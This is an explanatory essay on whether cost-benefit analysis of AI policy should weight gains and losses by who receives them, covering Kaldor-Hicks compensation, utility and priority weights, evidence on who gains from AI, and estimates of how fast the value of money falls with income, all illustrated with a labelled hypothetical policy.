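# Should cost-benefit analysis in the age of AI weight benefits by who receives them?

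## What cost-benefit analysis adds up, and what a weight changes

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a policy by putting a money value on its effects on people, adding up the gains and subtracting the losses. Governments use it for transport and energy projects, environmental rules and safety standards. If the gains exceed the losses, the policy has a positive net benefit, and an analyst who follows the method recommends it.

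Standard cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. A distributional weight (also called an equity weight or welfare weight) is a number the analyst multiplies a gain or loss by, depending on whose it is, so that a dollar to a cleaner might count as two and a dollar to a surgeon as a half. Economists have proposed such weights since the 1950s, but most analyses done in practice still leave them out.

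This old dispute now extends to AI policy. A policy that speeds up AI could make some people a good deal richer and others poorer, and whether it counts as an improvement may depend entirely on the weights. The dispute also bears on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. A dollar given to one person today may do more for later generations than a dollar given to another.

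### What people would pay

Analysts usually measure a benefit by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get it. If a household would pay up to $300 a year for a cleaner river, the clean-up is worth $300 a year to that household. For a harm, analysts ask how much money would make the person accept it. The legal scholar Adler (2013), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, calls these sums monetary equivalents, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds them up.

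The economists Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024) point out in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* that, for most goods, a richer person is willing to pay more for the same improvement than a poorer person with the same tastes. Income therefore affects the total even when no weights are applied. In Adler's example, higher-income residents value a pollution rule highly, while lower-income people pay for it through higher prices or lower wages. The rule passes if the first group's benefits exceed the second group's costs, and those benefits are counted as larger partly because the first group has more money.

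### An invented policy

Suppose a country with a median income of $50,000 is deciding whether to allow faster deployment of AI. The example is hypothetical, and its round numbers make the arithmetic easy to check.

| Who | Income | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-income group | $150,000 | +$12bn |
| Lower-income group | $25,000 | −$5bn |
| Unweighted net benefit | | +$7bn |

The figures cover what the members of the two groups gain and lose themselves, and leave out anything they go on to do for other people. We assume for now that these people are the ones who end up with the gains and losses. In practice, somebody has to work out who does. Equitable Growth (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to divide the affected population into income bins and then assign each bin its share of every cost and benefit. The invented policy has two bins.

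Without weights, it gains $7bn a year and passes. It still passes unless a dollar to the lower-income group counts for more than 2.4 times as much as a dollar to the higher-income group (12 divided by 5). That ratio is a break-even value, the value of an assumption at which the net benefit changes sign. It's useful early on because a person can ask whether 2.4 sounds too high or too low without first settling on an exact weight.

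### The winners could pay the losers

The standard justification for letting a $12bn gain to one group offset a $5bn loss to another is the Kaldor-Hicks test. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do so. Here the higher-income group could pay the lower-income group $5bn to cover its loss and keep $7bn.

The test came out of an argument about Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt people who owned farmland. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts Roy Harrod's 1938 argument that one could call this a gain for the whole community only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, and Lionel Robbins's view that economists had no warrant to assume this. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists didn't need the assumption.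 They had only to show that the country could compensate the landlords in full and have something left over. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes a passage in which Kaldor calls whether the country should actually pay them "a political question".

John Hicks took up the idea in the same year, but with reservations. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) observed that reformers had usually not paid the compensation, so that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think losers should always be paid, but he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a practical way of compensating them. He also wanted economists to count the cost of the compensation itself, since changing taxes changes how much people produce. He expected that many reforms with small gains would then fail. *Do Distributional Concerns Justify* (2025) similarly argues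 that taxing the winners from a carbon tax to compensate the losers can waste more than the carbon tax gained, though in other cases the two policies together still produce a net gain.

In a footnote relevant to AI, Hicks wrote that a hard-boiled economist would refuse to compensate people who lose from a change, because they should have allowed for the risk. Hicks thought this argument was probably decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. It is less convincing for a translator who chose the trade in 1995, when the risk from AI was hard to foresee. Hicks added that anyone who always treated the argument as decisive would seriously weaken the case for pursuing efficiency.

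The test also has a logical fault. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a move from one situation to another can pass the test, and so can the move back. Fleurbaey and Hammitt give a simple example in which two people with identical tastes, one rich and one poor, swap places. Each values the swap from their new position, so the newly rich person names a larger sum than the newly poor one, and the swap passes. Swapping back passes for the same reason. To avoid this, the weights have to change as people's circumstances change, so fixed weights aren't enough.

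### Equal weights are weights

Kaldor and Hicks wanted to spare economists from comparing one person's gain with another person's loss. Their method succeeds if someone pays the compensation, because then nobody loses. If nobody pays it, the lower-income group in the invented policy is $5bn worse off, and anyone who approves the policy based on its total has decided that this group's $5bn loss matters less than the others' $12bn gain.

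The economist Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, puts this formally: the Kaldor-Hicks test is "mathematically equivalent" to giving everyone a weight of 1 at every income. The OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* shows it with two people, R, who gains €200, and P, who loses €100. Written out in full, the net benefit is

*a*(R) × 200 − *a*(P) × 100,

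and the conventional result of +€100 comes from setting both *a*'s to 1. If P's weight is 2 and R's stays at 1, the project only breaks even.

Hicks wrote that equal weights were "just one possible system of weights like the rest", which was why he wanted a method that needed no weights. He also complained that Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, who had built the older method, ignored the difference between a rich person's dollar and a poor person's, although their own principles gave them reason to consider it.

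None of this makes equal weights wrong, and the OECD chapter lists the usual defences of them. Governments can redistribute by other means. People who lose from one project may win from the next. The distribution of income may also already be as good as it can be, in which case moving a dollar from one person to another neither helps nor hurts. Fleurbaey and Hammitt accept a version of this last defence for small reforms, provided that the government has redistributed money as well as possible, but they add that the argument gets harder once taxes affect how much people work. All these defences are claims about how a country is run, and they could be false, so a weight of 1 needs a defence as much as a weight of 2 does.

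An analyst may also give some people a weight of zero before adding up the benefits and costs, by not counting them at all. The textbook chapter *Distributionally Weighted Cost-Benefit Analysis* calls this the question of standing and gives the example of whether a US study of acid rain should count the Canadians downwind. The invented policy counts only people in one country. Because firms sell AI across borders, leaving out everyone else is a large decision to make by default.

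### Two reasons a dollar might count for more

If the weights need a defence, it helps to know what goes into them. The social value of an extra dollar to a person has two terms:

value of a dollar to person *i* = (*u* × *p*) + *k*

The first factor, *u*, is the utility weight, or how much wellbeing an extra dollar brings that person. Economists call this the marginal utility of money. An extra $100 brings more wellbeing to someone on $25,000 than to someone on $150,000, though economists disagree about how much more.

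The second factor, *p*, is the priority weight, which gives extra value to a gain in wellbeing because its recipient is worse off. It applies after *u*, so if two people gain the same amount of wellbeing, *p* counts the gain for more when it goes to the one with the worse life. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) gives an example with weights from a UK survey. One policy moves 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3, and another, at the same cost, moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. The second policy helps more people, but the survey's median weights are 100 for a step up from level 2 and 50 for a step up from level 8, so the first has the higher weighted total, 100,000 to 75,000.

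The product of *u* and *p* comes from a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's wellbeing into one ranking of outcomes. When one person gets slightly more money, the function's value changes by the extra wellbeing the money brings them, multiplied by how much extra wellbeing counts under the rule for someone at that level of wellbeing. Fleurbaey and Hammitt derive the weight this way, and Adler arrives at the same product. Under a utilitarian rule, which just adds up wellbeing, *p* is 1 for everyone, so the weight is *u*.

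The last piece, *k*, is instrumental value, which is the value of what the recipient then does for other people, now or later. Someone who gets a dollar may pay tax on it, invest it in a firm that hires, or spend it on a child's schooling. To find *k*, the analyst follows the money to the people it reaches and values each person's gain using that person's own *u* and *p*. *k* can be negative, because people who receive money sometimes work a little less and pay less tax, which leaves everyone else slightly poorer.

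Tax theory has used a narrow form of this second term for decades. *Mirrlees meets Diamond-Mirrlees* (Scheuer and Werning, 2016) starts from a formula that Peter Diamond published in 1975, in which the social value of giving someone income combines a welfare weight, the marginal utility of consumption, and the effect of the person's response on tax revenue. An account that included inventions, or growth over a century, would need far more evidence than tax returns provide. It would also have to avoid double counting. If the analysis already counts the jobs an investor creates as a benefit to the people hired, it can't count them again in the investor's *k*.

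The first term is about the recipient and the second is about everyone else, so they can favour different groups. Suppose the first term is 1 for the higher-income group and 3 for the lower-income group. The policy's gains then count as $12bn and its losses as $15bn, so it fails by $3bn. Now suppose each dollar to the higher-income group also brings other people 50 cents' worth of benefit, against 10 cents for the lower-income group. The gains rise to $18bn and the losses to $15.5bn, so the policy passes by $2.5bn. The formula doesn't require *k* to favour the higher-income group. If the children's schooling turns out to matter more than the investment, the second term will favour the lower-income group, as the first does.

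### The main positions

People who disagree about weights mostly disagree about which parts of the formula to use:

- No weights: count every dollar as 1, so that the invented policy passes by $7bn.
- Utility weights: multiply each gain and loss by *u*, because money does less for people who have more of it.
- Priority weights: multiply by *p* as well, because a gain in wellbeing matters more the worse off its recipient is, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism.
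- Growth first: put most of the emphasis on *k*, because gains that spread and compound may eventually do more good than help for the people who are worst off today.
- Redistribution through taxes: choose the policy with the largest unweighted total and help the losers through taxes and transfers, which may cost less than choosing a worse policy for their sake.

Some of these positions are compatible, so a person can accept utility weights and also think that *k* is large. The tax position leads to the same answer on the invented policy as using no weights, but it is a much weaker reason to go ahead if the transfers never arrive.

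### Why AI raises the stakes

The choice of weights may not matter much for a bus lane or a new bridge, because the sums are small and the people who lose this time may gain from the next project. The OECD chapter already expresses doubt that gains and losses even out this way. They would be less likely to if AI kept favouring the same owners and occupations at the expense of the same others, though who gains from AI is still in dispute.

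Uneven growth can be worth noticeably less than its total, even to someone with no view about fairness. Hendren weighted US income gains by what it costs the government to move a dollar to people at each income level through the tax system. Growth between 1979 and 2012 came to about $18,000 per household, or about $15,000 after adjusting for the cost of spreading it evenly. The difference across all households was roughly $400bn.

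Adding up what people would pay is also less reliable when changes are large. The method is logically sound if relative prices don't change, and Feldman notes that cost-benefit studies normally assume they don't. A technology that made legal advice cheap while rents stayed high would break that assumption.

A weight based on someone's present income is accurate only for small gains and losses. For larger ones, as Adler explains, the weight depends on the policy itself, and Fleurbaey and Hammitt suggest averaging the weights before and after the change. If the invented policy's $5bn loss fell on 50 million people at $100 each, a weight for someone on $25,000 would be accurate enough. If it fell instead on 500,000 people with that income at $10,000 each, they would end up on $15,000, and losing the last dollar would hurt them much more than losing the first.

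## Who ends up with the gains and losses from AI

The invented policy came with a table of who gains and who loses. For a real AI policy, an analyst has to estimate the incidence, meaning who ends up with the gains and losses after prices, wages, rents and profits adjust.

The first people to receive a gain from AI often don't keep it, because gains and losses can move from one market to the next. This is called pass-through. The call centre operator TP, for example, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. TP's shareholders gain first. If rival operators also cut their costs and bid lower for contracts, the banks and airlines that hire them get part of the saving. If the banks then compete for customers, some of it goes to account holders. Losses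 can spread too, since call centre workers who lose their jobs may apply for other office work and hold down pay for people who never worked in a call centre.

In the simplest cases, pass-through changes who receives a gain but not its size, so it matters only to an analyst who weights dollars by recipient. Suppose again that a dollar to the lower-income group counts as 3 and a dollar to the higher-income group counts as 1.

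| What happens next | Higher-income group | Lower-income group | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody passes anything on | +$12bn | −$5bn | +$7bn | −$3bn |
| Firms pass $3bn to lower-income customers in lower prices | +$9bn | −$2bn | +$7bn | +$3bn |
| Higher-income landlords collect $1bn more from lower-income tenants | +$13bn | −$6bn | +$7bn | −$5bn |

The weights are the same in every row, but the policy passes only in the second.

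### Wages and jobs

Most people get most of their income from work. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, work that a technology can take over tends to lose value, while necessary work that it can't do tends to gain value.

It's unclear which incomes that helps, because AI can do parts of both well-paid and badly paid jobs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) rates management, finance, computing, engineering, law and education as above the median in both pay and exposure to AI. Nursing aides have below-median pay and low exposure, while office and administrative workers have low pay and high exposure. Exposure can also be an advantage. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, points out that workers with little exposure do better if AI mostly replaces people, but get left behind if it mostly makes people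 more productive (Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*).

Exposure scores also predict only roughly who uses AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores with actual use and found that they predict between 5% and 53% of the differences in use across occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores suggest, but they could still lose work to it, because an employer can automate a clerk's tasks whether or not the clerk uses AI.

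The economists Makridis and Johnston studied changes in pay using records that cover over 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024. Their method relies on the same industry employing different kinds of people in different states. The oil industry in Texas, for instance, has a different mix of programmers and bid writers from Oklahoma's. They scored each industry in each state by its exposure to generative AI, meaning how much of its pre-pandemic work the technology could affect. By 2024, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger wage bill.

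Wages make up roughly 60% of output in these industries, so a 4.8% larger wage bill equals 2.9% of output. If output grows by 10%, workers get about 29 cents of each extra dollar and the owners of capital get the other 71. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026), the working paper behind these results, puts the output gain at 7% instead. With the same wage bill, workers would get about 41 cents of each extra dollar, still well below their usual share of 60 cents.

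The same increase in exposure to AI raised hourly wages by 1.4% for college graduates and by 0.46% for everyone else. Employment rose by about 4% where AI needed a person to work with it, but didn't change significantly where AI could do the task alone, and total wages there fell slightly.

The design rules out causes that affected a whole state or a whole industry nationwide, but not causes that affected one industry in one state, such as remote programmers moving to Texas. The effects began in 2021, when many people were moving, though Makridis and Johnston attribute the early start to workplace tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. Their data end in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

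A gain for an industry can hide losses for some of the people in it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen which found that employment had fallen notably among early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Employment held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) adds that employers have so far adjusted employment more than base pay, and that the data alone can't establish how much of this AI caused. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the deterioration earlier.

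These young workers are hard to weight. A 23-year-old who can't find a first programming job has a very low income this year but may have a high lifetime income. Weights based on annual income would treat this person like someone who will be poor for decades.

Two other results are more encouraging. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, whose work Makridis and Johnston summarise, found no significant effect of chatbots on wages or hours in Danish records. But they compared users with non-users in the same occupation, which misses any change that affects both. Barr also describes an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%, with the largest improvements among those who had done worst unaided. That could narrow gaps in pay, but everyone in the experiment had been to college, so it is weak evidence about the pay gap between a surgeon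 and a cleaner.

### Profits and share prices

Whatever workers and customers don't get goes to owners, and ownership is much more unequal than pay. Barr reports that the top fifth of US households earn 52% of income, while the top tenth hold 59% of wealth and the bottom half hold less than 3%. If companies paid out their AI profits in proportion to wealth, the bottom half would get less than 3 cents of each dollar. The true figure is probably lower, because wealth includes houses, and ordinary households own a larger share of housing than of stocks.

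When investors expect an AI company to earn larger profits later, its share price rises now. An analyst who counts both the rise in price and the later profits therefore counts the same gain twice.

The national figures fit a shift of income towards owners. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that people and companies earn from production. 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 when workers get less than half of it. A separate official measure of labour's share also fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter. That measure stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

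None of this proves that AI is the cause. Pay's share of income had already fallen from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% by the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Jayakumar (2026), in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay*, quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, labour's share was at its lowest since the Great Depression. Workers have also lost bargaining power since the labour shortages of the pandemic, a cause that Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) emphasises.

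Even so, the decline has sped up sharply. The share fell by 6.6 points in the 45 years to 2025 and by another 1.8 in the year after that. AI may well be part of the reason, but anything else that quickly raised profits would have the same effect on this statistic.

A smaller share for workers doesn't have to mean lower pay either. In the industries that Makridis and Johnston studied, the wage bill grew, but output grew faster, so workers' share shrank. Cost-benefit analysis would count a 1% raise as a small gain for the worker, even if the company's profits rose by 20% and the split seemed unfair.

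Naked Capitalism's *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (2026) presents a regional study for 2000 to 2017 in which AI innovation was associated with a smaller labour share of income. Medium- and high-skilled workers lost more than low-skilled workers, largely because low-skilled employment grew a little, even though low-skilled wages stagnated or fell. Those years came before chatbots, so the pattern may not have lasted. If it has, some of the invented policy's $5bn loss falls on the higher-income group.

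### Lower prices and free services

Customers gain when they pay less for something than they were willing to pay, a difference economists call consumer surplus. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot and gets it free is $30 a month better off, although no money changes hands. National accounts can leave out gains like this. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) cites Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that the accounts may understate AI's contribution when it improves quality, saves time or produces things that markets price badly. The labour share would not include these gains either, so a household could be better off even as its share of measured income falls.

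Well-educated people use AI more, at least at work. In the Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school education or less. Measuring benefits by willingness to pay adds to this skew, since richer people will usually pay more for the same chatbot.

People who never use AI can still benefit if it lowers prices. If AI makes insurance claims cheaper to handle, and insurers compete, every policyholder gains. How widely the gains spread depends heavily on competition. In Barr's optimistic scenario, AI becomes a cheap commodity and everyone shares the gains, while in his pessimistic one, a few firms dominate and most of the return goes to their owners. Barr said in November 2026 that competition among AI companies had so far kept access relatively broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

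Who gains also depends on which goods and services AI makes cheaper. Poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on rent and food, and AI has lowered the price of translation more than the price of housing. Cheaper production can also eliminate jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* explains that the effect on workers depends on demand for what the firm sells. If AI makes translators twice as productive and customers want only a little more translation, a translation agency needs fewer translators.

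### Tax revenue

Governments share in gains and losses through taxes and benefits. Someone who loses a job pays less tax and may claim benefits, so other taxpayers bear some of the loss. Governments also tax income differently when it shifts from wages to profits. US payroll taxes, for example, apply to wages but not to dividends.

Who gains from the tax revenue AI brings in depends on how the government uses it. Suppose the invented policy's $12bn gain is before tax and the government collects a quarter of it, or $3bn. If it spends the money on services that the lower-income group values at their full cost, the weighted result is the same as when firms passed on $3bn in lower prices, and the policy passes. If it cuts income tax for people on $150,000, the money returns to the group it came from and the policy fails. An analyst therefore has to assume how the revenue will be used, even before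 considering whether to tax AI gains more heavily.

### Differences between countries

An AI company can have its shareholders in one country, its customers in fifty and the workers it displaces in another. Call centres are a good example because they have given many people in poorer countries their first office job. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

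Workers who leave don't usually move to better-paid jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, only 10.8% of those who change jobs move to technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. A call centre worker in Manila may earn well by local standards and still be much poorer than anyone in the invented policy's lower-income group, so an analyst who counted foreigners at all would give that worker's loss a very large weight.

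Whether AI caused the decline is less certain. Revelio notes that the decline coincided with the rise of chatbots and, more tellingly, that call centre employment in middle-income countries moved in step with other office work before ChatGPT and fell behind it afterwards. But that gap could also have opened because customers can manage their accounts through ordinary apps, or because companies hired too many agents during the pandemic.

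Other reports describe growth instead. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg) reports that overseas call centre employment is rising fast. These accounts may be compatible with Revelio's because the Philippine figure covers far more than call centres. The global decline also started in rich countries, so some of the lost jobs may have moved abroad.

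Revelio also cites a working paper from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, which found that the jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment in lower-income countries. They tend to be the entry-level office jobs that women and young people have used to get into steady work. The harm could be serious for people who had counted on those jobs, but a national average would make it look minor.

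### Tracing the benefits of a railway

Pass-through is a problem even for transport schemes, which are much simpler than AI. When the UK Department for Transport was considering weights for these schemes, it asked the consultancy Systra and researchers at the University of Leeds whether the benefits ultimately go to firms, workers, landowners or the government. The final report, *Distribution Incidence Research* (Batley, 2026), called the arguments for weights "persuasive" but could not provide the figures needed to trace the benefits.

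Suppose a new railway makes commuting cheaper. If firms compete hard and can hire as many workers as they want at a constant cost, they pass the whole saving to customers in lower prices. If the benefit depends on living near a station and nobody can build more homes there, landlords can take all of it by raising rents. Between these extremes, several groups share the saving, and a monopoly can keep part of it as profit. When markets are competitive, the total benefit is the same whoever receives it, which is why transport analysts could go so long without asking who gains.

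The team built a small illustrative spreadsheet model. When the supply of workers responded strongly to pay, employers got 95% of the saving and workers 5%. When it responded less, employers got 80% and workers 20%. Customers and firms split the benefit in the goods market in the same proportions, with customers getting the larger share. These numbers came from assumptions, and the team could not find the evidence to replace them with real ones. Its literature review took only a few days, so a longer search might find it.

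Some economists think analysts can safely ignore other markets. Batley discusses two examples by Matthew Kotchen and Arik Levinson, a tax on sugary drinks in Mexico and the price of heating oil in the US. The knock-on losses in the markets for milk and natural gas were about 0.03% and 0.3% of the main effect. Batley doubts that transport is so simple, because so many businesses use it and it affects the price of land. The small percentages are also less reassuring for a weighted analysis, because they measure only how much the total changes, and the analyst also needs to know who gains or loses.

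Ideally, Batley would have the department build a model that follows benefits through every market to people at each level of income, but this would take several years. Until then, the report recommends weighting travellers' benefits by income and leaving out the other markets, which assumes that travellers keep the benefits they first receive.

### When every market moves at once

AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology that most industries can use. A railway mainly affects land and jobs along its route, but AI can change pay in one occupation and prices in another country at the same time, and these changes affect each other. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) argue that economists therefore have to model wages, the value of skills and moves between occupations together, across the whole labour market. The transport department's short cut would also work badly here, because it would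 assign all of TP's savings to TP's shareholders, regardless of how much of the money later reached bank customers.

An analyst can still calculate how much of the gain would have to reach the lower-income group to change the decision. In the invented policy, where each dollar to that group counts as 3, every $1bn that moves from the higher-income group to the lower-income group improves the weighted total by $2bn. The policy starts $3bn short, so it breaks even when $1.5bn moves, or one-eighth of the original $12bn gain. Makridis and Johnston estimate that workers get 29 cents of each extra dollar, more than twice that share. But college graduates got the larger raises, so it is uncertain whether an eighth of the gain would reach people on $25,000.

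## How the falling value of money produces a weight

How much of an AI gain has to reach people on $25,000 depends on how much more a dollar is worth to them than to people on $150,000. The examples so far have assumed it is worth three times as much. Economists usually calculate this ratio from the two incomes and the elasticity of marginal utility, written η (eta), which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises.

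The calculation starts with a utility function, a formula that converts income into wellbeing. The most common one is

wellbeing = (income^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

where ^ means "to the power of". At η = 1 this would mean dividing by zero, so economists use the logarithm of income instead, which is what the formula approaches as η gets close to 1. The slope of the function is the extra wellbeing that one more dollar brings, and it works out at 1 ÷ income^η. Dividing the slope at the recipient's income by the slope at a reference income, usually the median, gives the utility weight:

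weight = (reference income ÷ recipient's income)^η

When income rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about η%. If η is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone and every weight is 1. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone on $10,000 as to someone on $100,000. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) reports that Daniel Bernoulli, who invented the mathematical idea of utility in 1738, assumed η was 1.

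With a reference income of $50,000, the weights are:

| Income | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,500 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.06 | 16.00 |
| $25,000 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.46 | 4.00 |
| $50,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $100,000 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| $150,000 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| $500,000 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

### The invented policy with utility weights

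The invented policy gives $12bn to people on $150,000 and costs people on $25,000 $5bn. Multiplying each sum by its weight gives:

| η | The gain counts as | The loss counts as | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.00bn | $5.00bn | +$7.00bn |
| 0.5 | $6.93bn | $7.07bn | −$0.14bn |
| 1 | $4.00bn | $10.00bn | −$6.00bn |
| 1.3 | $2.88bn | $12.31bn | −$9.43bn |
| 2 | $1.33bn | $20.00bn | −$18.67bn |

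One group earns six times as much as the other, and the policy's break-even ratio is 2.4, so the break-even η solves 6^η = 2.4 and is about 0.49. The threefold ratio in the earlier examples corresponds to an η of about 0.61.

A higher η also raises the share of the gain that has to reach the lower-income group. That share was an eighth with the threefold ratio. At η = 1, it is 30%, or $3.6bn of the $12bn, which is slightly more than the 29 cents of each extra dollar that went to workers in Makridis and Johnston's estimate.

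The table gives net benefits in dollars to a person on the median income. If the analyst instead uses a reference income of $25,000, the result at η = 1 is −$3bn rather than −$6bn, because a dollar is worth twice as much to a person on that income. The choice of reference doesn't change the sign, but an analyst can't compare the −$6bn with another project's unweighted cost without first putting both in the same units.

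The loss counts for more if fewer people bear it. If 500,000 people lose $10,000 each, then at η = 1 the weight rises from 2 on the first dollar each person loses to 3.33 on the last. The weight averages about 2.55, so the $5bn loss counts as $12.8bn, instead of the $10bn it would count as at a constant weight of 2.

### Asking people how satisfied they are

The most direct way to estimate η is to ask people how happy or satisfied they are and compare their answers with their incomes. Layard and colleagues used six surveys that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 10, allowed for differences in age, sex, education, marriage and work, and compared people only with others in the same country and year. Then they tried values of η from 0 to 3 to find the one that fitted best.

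The best value was between 1.19 and 1.34 in every survey, and 1.26 for all six together, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. It varied little by sex, age or education. Two of the surveys questioned the same people year after year, so the researchers could also check what happened when a person's income changed. The curve had a similar shape, so it is less likely to reflect only differences between the kinds of people who become rich and poor.

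The method assumes that a step from 4 to 5 is as large a gain in wellbeing as a step from 8 to 9, and that people all use the scale in the same way. If each of the top few points covers a larger gain in wellbeing than the points below, reported happiness will level off at high incomes even if actual wellbeing doesn't, and the estimate of η will be too high. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this in the German survey, where happier people's answers fluctuated less from year to year. Correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24. The correction itself assumes that actual wellbeing fluctuates equally at every level.

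The analysis also excluded the people with the highest and lowest incomes, about 5% at each end, because the pattern there was unclear. The result is therefore better evidence for comparing a cleaner with a surgeon than for comparing a cleaner with the founder of an AI company.

### Inferring it from choices

Economists more often infer η from what people do, such as the decisions they make about risk. The more average income people will give up for certainty, the higher their η. Suppose a coin toss will give someone an income of either $25,000 or $100,000, which is $62,500 on average. Someone whose η is 1 would find a guaranteed $50,000 just as good, and someone whose η is 2 would accept as little as $40,000.

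Estimates of η from risky choices vary widely. Layard and colleagues cite a study of game shows that put η close to 0 and a study of insurance purchases that put it above 10. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, inferred a value of 2.19 from how much insurance British people buy. But people also buy insurance because they misjudge a risk or have no savings to fall back on, and neither has much to do with how fast the value of money falls.

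A second method estimates η from saving. When interest rates rise, people have a reason to spend less now and more later. If they strongly prefer steady spending, which implies a high η, they won't change their plans much. In the standard model, a one-point rise in the interest rate raises consumption growth by 1 ÷ η points a year. Groom and Maddison applied this to British data from 1970 to 2011 and got an η of about 1.6, which means a one-point rise adds about 0.6 points to consumption growth. The model assumes that households can borrow and save as they like and that last year's spending doesn't affect how much they enjoy this year's. Many households can't borrow freely, and many economists think habits matter.

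### Taxes and attitudes to inequality

Another approach looks at what governments do. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that equal taxation means equal sacrifice. If a government follows this principle, everyone loses the same amount of wellbeing by paying tax, and an analyst can work back from tax rates to η:

η = log(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ log(1 − average tax rate)

The marginal rate is the tax on the last dollar someone earns. Under a flat tax, the marginal and average rates are equal, so η is 1. If someone pays 20% of their income overall but 30% on the last dollar, η is about 1.6. Groom and Maddison estimated η at 1.52 from recent British income tax rates. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), a study for the UK Treasury, reports that tax rates from 1949 to 2010 give about 1.57.

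Governments also set taxes to raise money, to avoid discouraging work and to please voters, so the assumption of equal sacrifice is a strong one. If the government already gives priority to the worse off, tax rates reflect the utility weight multiplied by the priority weight. An analyst who takes η from those rates and then adds a priority weight counts that priority twice.

*What is the public's social welfare function?* summarizes studies that also ask the public about inequality, but directly, and their results depend heavily on the question. When researchers ask whether it would be right to take money from a richer person and give some of it to a poorer one, the answers usually imply a value between 0.1 and 0.5. When they ask people to choose between a richer, more unequal society and a poorer, more equal one, the answers imply values from 1 to over 3. The invented policy passes at almost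 every value in the first range and fails at every value in the second.

The low answers may have little to do with how fast the value of money falls. Someone can agree that a cleaner would get more out of $100 than a surgeon would, and still object to taking it from the surgeon because the surgeon earned it. Answers about whole societies may overstate how fast the value falls, because people may also dislike inequality for other reasons, such as its effect on crime or political influence.

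Readers can try a version of the first question on themselves using a thought experiment from the economist Arthur Okun. He imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket, and asked how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. Freeman and Groom calculate that when one person has twice as much as the other, the answer is 50% at η = 1, 65% at η = 1.5 and 75% at η = 2. The gap between the two groups in the invented policy is wider, so more can leak. At η = 1, taking a dollar from someone on $150,000 is worthwhile even if only 17 cents reaches someone on $25,000, and at η = 1.3, 10 cents is enough. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to prefer a lower η.

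### How far the estimates agree

| Evidence | η | Invented policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to transfers | 0.1 to 0.5 | +$5.4bn to −$0.1bn |
| Life satisfaction, six surveys | 1.26 | −$9.0bn |
| UK income tax | 1.52 | −$12.0bn |
| UK saving | 1.58 | −$12.9bn |
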